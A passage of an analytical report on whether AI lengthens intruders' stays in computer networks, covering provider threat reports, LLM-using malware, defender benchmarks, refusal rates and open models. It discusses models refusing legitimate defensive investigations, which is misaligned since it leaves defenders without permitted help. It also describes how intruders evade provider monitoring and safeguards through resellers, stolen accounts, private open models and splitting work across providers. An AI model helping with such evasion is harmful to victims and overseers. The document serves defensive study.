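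Google also found that APT27, a China-linked group, had used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a fleet of devices. Google thinks the devices probably formed a relay network, which hides where an intrusion comes from. Such a network can help an intruder persist, because defenders who block one address may soon face another. As with the Russian group's servers, APT27 used AI to help maintain the systems supporting an intrusion, rather than to find a new way to hide inside the victim's network.

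The most literal example of AI-assisted persistence is PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that queries Gemini to help keep itself running on the device. Other parts of the program, which don't appear to need a model, stop the owner from uninstalling it and allow its operators to restart it, so it would have been fairly persistent without AI. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store, and a phone with one owner differs greatly from a company network with a security team.

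HONESTCUE, malware that Google described in February, is more relevant to anti-forensics. It has Gemini write part of its code while it runs and leaves no copy of that code on the disk, so investigators have less to recover. But malware that avoids the disk is much older than language models. Google suspects that one person or a small group with modest skills was developing HONESTCUE, and that it was still a proof of concept.

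OpenAI's published evidence on intruders is older. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts, apparently belonging to Russian-speaking criminals, that sought help with malware, including features to avoid detection. OpenAI (2025) also banned accounts that used its models for phishing and scripting, and whose activity matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, such as Taiwan's semiconductor industry. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". This is close to the view that models speed up intrusions rather than prolong them.

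Since then, OpenAI's threat reports have concentrated on other subjects. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October) are both about influence campaigns.

Intruders may still be using OpenAI's models, since the company may have found such cases and kept them private or shared them only with governments. Its judgement that attackers gained speed but no new capability dates from before GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI rates as a critical cybersecurity risk. People who quote that judgement at the end of 2026 are relying on evidence about much weaker models.

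### What these reports leave out

A company that provides a model sees users' requests and the model's answers. When an agent does the work, the company may also see what the agent found in the victim's network, which is how Anthropic could describe some intrusions in detail. It usually can't see whether the victim's security team had noticed, or what the intruder did without the model. Security companies can investigate the victim's network but often can't tell whether the intruder used a model, as the earlier discussion of dwell-time statistics explained.

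Providers also choose which cases to publish, and Martin points out that Anthropic's September report gave no overall figures for how much misuse the company detects. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the published cases are most of the misuse detected or a small fraction of it. Verizon's finding that few of the techniques were uncommon comes from a large set of accounts, but a list of techniques can't show how long anyone stayed in a network either.

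The published cases also overrepresent careless intruders, as CrowdStrike's cases of AI agents did. AWS learned so much about the intruder it studied because the intruder had left plans and tools on a publicly accessible server. Rapid7 uncovered another AI-assisted operation after an employee at a monitored company opened a malicious file and set off an alert. The alert led investigators to a server that the attacker had left open.

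Patient spies are more likely to be missing from the public record, especially if they run open models on their own machines, where no provider can see the requests. The record may therefore understate how much AI helps the most careful intruders. It may also overstate how much AI helps the average misuser, because companies pick striking cases to publish, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

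Commercial interests are harder to judge because publishing these reports can both help and hurt a company. Anthropic argues in its GTG-1002 report that Claude's abilities are also crucial for defence, and AWS follows its account with a list of its own security products. Both companies have something to gain if readers take the threat seriously. But Anthropic also had to admit that Russian spies had used its product against Ukraine, which is bad publicity.

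David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop publishing such reports if nobody rewards or requires it. Anthropic's September report was easier to check than its account of GTG-1002 because it included technical indicators that other security teams could look for. Those indicators helped ReversingLabs compare the report with its own records.

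Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an intruder caused with AI than without it, but its cases don't make that comparison, which is a more basic problem than bias. Midnight Blizzard would be a good subject for the before-and-after study suggested earlier, because security companies tracked it for years before useful models existed.

Providers could use records they already have to count the days between an intruder's first and last requests about each victim the requests identify. This would give a minimum for how long the intruder was using AI against that victim. If an AI agent carried out the intrusion itself, the provider could start the count when the agent got in.

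The main difficulty is that many of these periods end when the provider bans the account, which doesn't mean that the intruder has left the network. An ordinary average would treat the ban as the end of the stay. If each stay has the same chance of ending on any day, a better estimate is:

Average stay ≈ total days observed ÷ number of stays that ended before a ban

Suppose a provider observes intruders in ten networks for a total of 300 days, and bans cut off its view of six of them while the intruders are still inside. Dividing 300 by the four stays that ended on record gives an estimated average stay of 75 days. The simple average of 30 days is too low because it treats the other six stays as if they ended when the record stopped. The 75-day estimate would still be rough, since an intruder who stops asking questions may have switched to another company's model rather than left the network.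 Measuring how much AI lengthens stays would also require a matching group of intruders who didn't use it. But the estimate would be the first published figure for how long AI-assisted intruders stay, and providers could calculate it without naming victims.

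## Whether defenders and model providers cancel the gain

How long an intruder stays depends on the defenders as well as the intruder, and defenders have AI too. Suppose that a model multiplies an intruder's daily chance of detection by a, and that better monitoring multiplies it by d. If that chance was small to begin with, then approximately:

New median dwell time = old median dwell time ÷ (a × d)

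If AI halves the daily chance of detection (a = ½) and better monitoring doubles it (d = 2), the median dwell time doesn't change. The table applies these invented effects to Mandiant's median of 14 days.

| | Monitoring as before | Monitoring twice as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder without a model | 14 days | 7 days |
| Intruder with a model | 28 days | 14 days |

The model doubles an intruder's stay under either kind of monitoring, from 14 days to 28 with the old monitoring and from 7 to 14 with the better monitoring. Better monitoring therefore cuts the uplift from 14 days to 7. The remaining uplift would not be visible in dwell-time statistics, because the stay would be 14 days both before and after the model and better monitoring were introduced.

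The gain may cancel out for only some victims. If only half of networks improve their monitoring, the median dwell time is 14 days in those networks, 28 days in the rest and about 19 days overall. Small firms where nobody reads the logs would mostly be among the networks that don't improve.

The closest thing to a field estimate of d comes from IBM's breach study, in which heavy users of security AI had a 65-day advantage. Against the overall average of 247 days, that makes them roughly 1.3 times as fast as other organisations. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would offset only part of a halved chance of detection, and a 14-day median would still rise to about 22 days. The rise in internal detection in Mandiant's cases may also reflect better monitoring, but the figures don't separate organisations that use AI from those that don't.

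Small improvements in monitoring can still greatly reduce an intruder's chance of staying hidden, because every action risks being noticed. In the earlier example of 50 actions, raising the chance of being noticed from 2% to 3% per action cuts the chance of remaining unnoticed from 36% to 22%. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly argue that modest gains in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success. They also expect AI agents to be harder to detect than conventional attackers, partly because agents can vary their behaviour and blend in with the legitimate agents that companies now use. In the British agency's experience so far, however, attackers' agents have been noisy.

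### Finding every trace of an intrusion

An attacking agent can usually tell when it has succeeded, because it either controls its target or doesn't. A defender searching the logs doesn't know how many malicious events they contain, so it can't easily tell when it has found them all.

Simbian, a company that sells AI security software, tested this kind of search in April 2026. Its benchmark gave models a database of Windows logs from simulated attacks and asked them to find the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the evidence for every ATT&CK tactic. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that none of the 11 models passed, across more than 880 runs. Jacobs reports in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic. It found 63% for its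 strongest tactic but only 25% for Collection, which covers gathering data to steal. Some mid-priced models stopped early because they treated the search as complete.

Simbian's own paper, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), reports a much lower score for the same model, with Opus 4.6 correctly flagging only 3.8% of malicious events in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 records. If Collection was the model's weakest tactic, its scores by tactic all fell between 25% and 63%, and no weighted average of them could be as low as 3.8%, so the two sets of results must count different things. One action can leave many log entries, and the higher scores may count finding any of them as a success.

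Even the lower figure could be enough to end an intruder's dwell time, because a defender needs only one good clue to notice an intrusion. If an intruder leaves 100 malicious events and a model finds each with an independent 3.8% chance, then:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.038)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The real chance would be lower, because a model that misses one event will probably miss similar ones. Somebody also has to believe the alert, which is less likely if it arrives among many false ones.

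Removing the intruder is harder because every way back into the network has to be found. Suppose there are three, and a model has a 46% chance of finding each. It would find all three only about 10% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding all three, it would need about a 97% chance of finding each. A model could therefore shorten dwell time without being good enough to end an intruder's persistence.

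This also makes defence harder to score. A test of attack can count reaching the target as success, whatever route the agent took, but a test of defence needs a complete list of the traces and a judgement about which of them matter. Without that judgement, a model that finds 99 of 100 traces scores 99% even if the one it missed is a hidden account that lets the intruder stay. A model that found only that account would score 1%, though it may have found the one thing the defenders needed to remove.

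Newer models do well when somebody guides the investigation. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 31 questions about two simulated incidents, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points. But for 23 of the questions, the model received context from earlier steps in the investigation. The questions have also been public for years, and some models could answer many of them without looking at the logs. The score is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice a new intrusion by itself.

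Rebuilding a whole attack without clues remains difficult. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 450 sets of logs. The best system scored 0.89 out of 1 for describing individual actions but only 0.65 for getting the order and causes of an attack right. Results worsened as the number of log files grew. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and a language model did the grading, so 0.65 is only a rough guide to what defenders can get from AI now.

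How a model is set up also affects its performance. Simbian told SecurityBrief that it gets 95% accuracy in customers' networks by surrounding models with other software. Simbian sells such software, so it benefits when models do badly without it. But independent researchers have also found that the surrounding software makes a large difference.

### From an alert to a removal

In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) built a defender that combines a language model with fixed rules and tested it on two practice networks. When given raw logs, even the best model was 3.7 times too slow to keep up, only 3.8% of its alerts were correct, and running it for a year would have cost $37 million. The researchers therefore had ordinary software condense the logs into a short list of suspicious signs, which cut the cost by a factor of about 18,000.

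In the finished system, fixed rules respond immediately to known signs of attack, while the model connects evidence from different machines and keeps a record of what the defenders have already tried. One simulated attacker kept returning with a stolen credential. The rules alone ended each session but left the credential usable, so the attacker could come back indefinitely. With the model, the system detected the pattern and restricted the credential. It therefore handled persistence better than the smaller AI defender in the earlier tests, which failed at this step.

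The system still can't finish every clean-up. Boboila's team doesn't think any automated defender can safely reset a network's main administrator password during an attack, because services nobody has listed may be using it. The defender can only block the account and ask a person to take over. The intruder returns if it lifts the block too early, but legitimate work suffers if the block stays in place. Unlike a skilled spy, the simulated attackers also didn't adapt to the defender's behaviour.

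People may be better at judging that trade-off. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, ran 134 two-hour episodes on a practice network of 37 machines. The defender could shut down a machine or cut it off from the rest of the network. Some of the automated defenders had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and another followed a rule to act on every alert. None was a language model. Five people experienced in reading logs did the same job.

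The researchers scored the attacker's damage and the disruption the defender caused, with lower scores being better. These are the average scores with simulated office workers on the network.

| Defender | Roaming attacker: damage | Roaming attacker: disruption | Direct attacker: damage | Direct attacker: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Simple rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
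| Best trained agent | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

Against the direct attacker, both automated defenders in the table limited the damage more than people did, but they caused at least five times as much disruption. They often reacted to false alarms, and the simulated office work roughly doubled the rate of false alerts. A company facing this disruption would probably turn the system off or make it less sensitive, which would help a quiet intruder.

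Two or three people faced each attacker, so the averages for human defenders are uncertain. The attacker started from a machine that the defenders could neither monitor nor shut down, and they could never remove the attacker completely. The experiment therefore tests containment and can't show how long an attacker would have stayed.

Removing intruders can take months, even for a government. In November 2026, Bulgaria announced that it had interrupted an espionage operation that had had covert access to its administration's networks for five years. According to the announcement, which Whitehouse quotes, several ministries and intelligence agencies had been working on the case since August. It describes the attackers' ability to move between systems as "now limited", which is more cautious than saying that they have gone. The intrusion began before useful language models existed, but AI that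 could quickly trace five years of access would have helped the defenders.

Britain's NCSC hopes for AI agents that detect and contain breaches in real time, according to Futurescot. But Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, recently warned that such systems were not yet mature enough to rely on, and that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

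### What a provider can see and refuse

A model's provider may notice an intruder whom the victim can't see. The victim's daily chance of detecting an intruder on an unmonitored firewall is close to zero, but an intruder who uses a commercial model there sends requests to the provider. If the provider had even a 1% chance each day of recognising the intrusion and warning the victim, the median stay would be about 69 days. One provider noticed GTG-1002's espionage campaign from its own records.

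Warning the victim matters more than banning the intruder's account, because only the victim can close off access the intruder has already set up. A ban takes away the intruder's model, but the Russian group's token-renewal jobs, for instance, could have kept running afterward. Those jobs would be harder to repair when something changed, so a ban might eventually shorten the stay.

Providers also try to prevent models from helping intruders. In Kassianik and colleagues' attack exercises, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model, refused none and succeeded in 86%. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, so they don't show how these models respond to requests for help staying in a network. The researchers also ended each attempt at the first refusal, whereas refusals in RAND's trial of advice slowed some participants but didn't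 necessarily stop them.

Refusals can hurt defenders, because investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out. Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 attempts at the defensive investigations. Boboila and colleagues say their defender needs fixed rules to fall back on, partly because a provider might refuse to process incident data. A refusal during an incident could give the intruder more time, so safeguards can slightly lengthen some stays as well as shorten others.

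Verified access can reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The first, Daybreak Blue, removes the system that screens cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI admits can block legitimate defensive work. The second, Daybreak Red, adds a model trained to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI measured how often each option completed requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login.

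| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The gap between 2% and 95% suggests that OpenAI can give specialists much more help without giving it to everyone. But the table mostly covers requests that an authorised attacker would make, so it doesn't show how much Daybreak Blue helps someone investigating an intrusion. The gap also makes a verified account worth stealing. OpenAI monitors these accounts and has required individual users to protect them with hardware security keys since September 2026.

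### Open models, resellers and stolen accounts

Safeguards on the best models matter less if intruders can get nearly the same help elsewhere, and many already do. The NCSC's November post attributes the low cost of recent attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to commercial models without the provider's permission.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates how much intruders lose by using an open model. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model the institute had tested, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because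 it used only a few networks.

Open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. An intruder who wants to run an agent on many networks for months may care more about price than about having the best model.

The gap between open and closed models may not stay this small. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that later American measurements still put Chinese models well behind American ones.

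These comparisons measure attacking ability rather than stealth, because the institute's networks had no active defenders. Irregular's evasion scores hardly changed across three successive OpenAI models. If models from different companies show the same pattern, an intruder who switches to a model six months behind may lose a good deal of hacking ability but very little stealth. Safeguards on the newest models would then be less useful against long stays than against break-ins. A published evasion score for an open model would help test whether this is true.

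An example with invented numbers shows how much safeguards could achieve despite the alternatives. Suppose the best closed model adds 14 days to an intruder's stay and an open model adds 7. Without safeguards, everyone uses the closed model. With them, 70% of intruders switch to the open model, 20% reach the closed one through resellers or stolen accounts, and 10% go without:

Average gain = 0.7 × 7 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.7 days

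The safeguards remove 45% of the gain, although they stop only a tenth of intruders from using AI. If the open model added 13 days instead of 7, the safeguards would remove only 15%. Their value therefore depends mainly on how much worse the alternative models are at helping intruders stay longer.

Keeping intruders off the best closed models until open models catch up hinders a criminal who wants to attack this month more than a spy who can wait. A spy who stays for 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM cases, will still be inside when an open model reaches the level that the best closed model had on the first day. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they use it, for example to start monitoring the devices where such spies hide.

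Open models also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open models to fend off an attack. A defender who runs a model privately doesn't have to send sensitive logs to another company, and no provider can withdraw the model during an incident.

But an intruder can also run a model privately, and then the provider can't see the requests, ban the user or improve the model's safeguards. Resellers and stolen accounts hide less because the provider still receives the requests, though under someone else's name and perhaps mixed with other customers' work. Strict enforcement could therefore push the most careful intruders towards models that nobody monitors, but leaving a known intruder's account open would mean continuing to help with the intrusion.

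Even on commercial models, an intruder can divide the work so that no single provider sees much of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange in which model and cloud providers would share signs of misuse. It could reveal an intruder who planned with one model and wrote code with another. It couldn't cover requests to a model running on the intruder's own computer, so detecting that intruder would depend on the victim's monitoring and any traces the intruder left with other companies.
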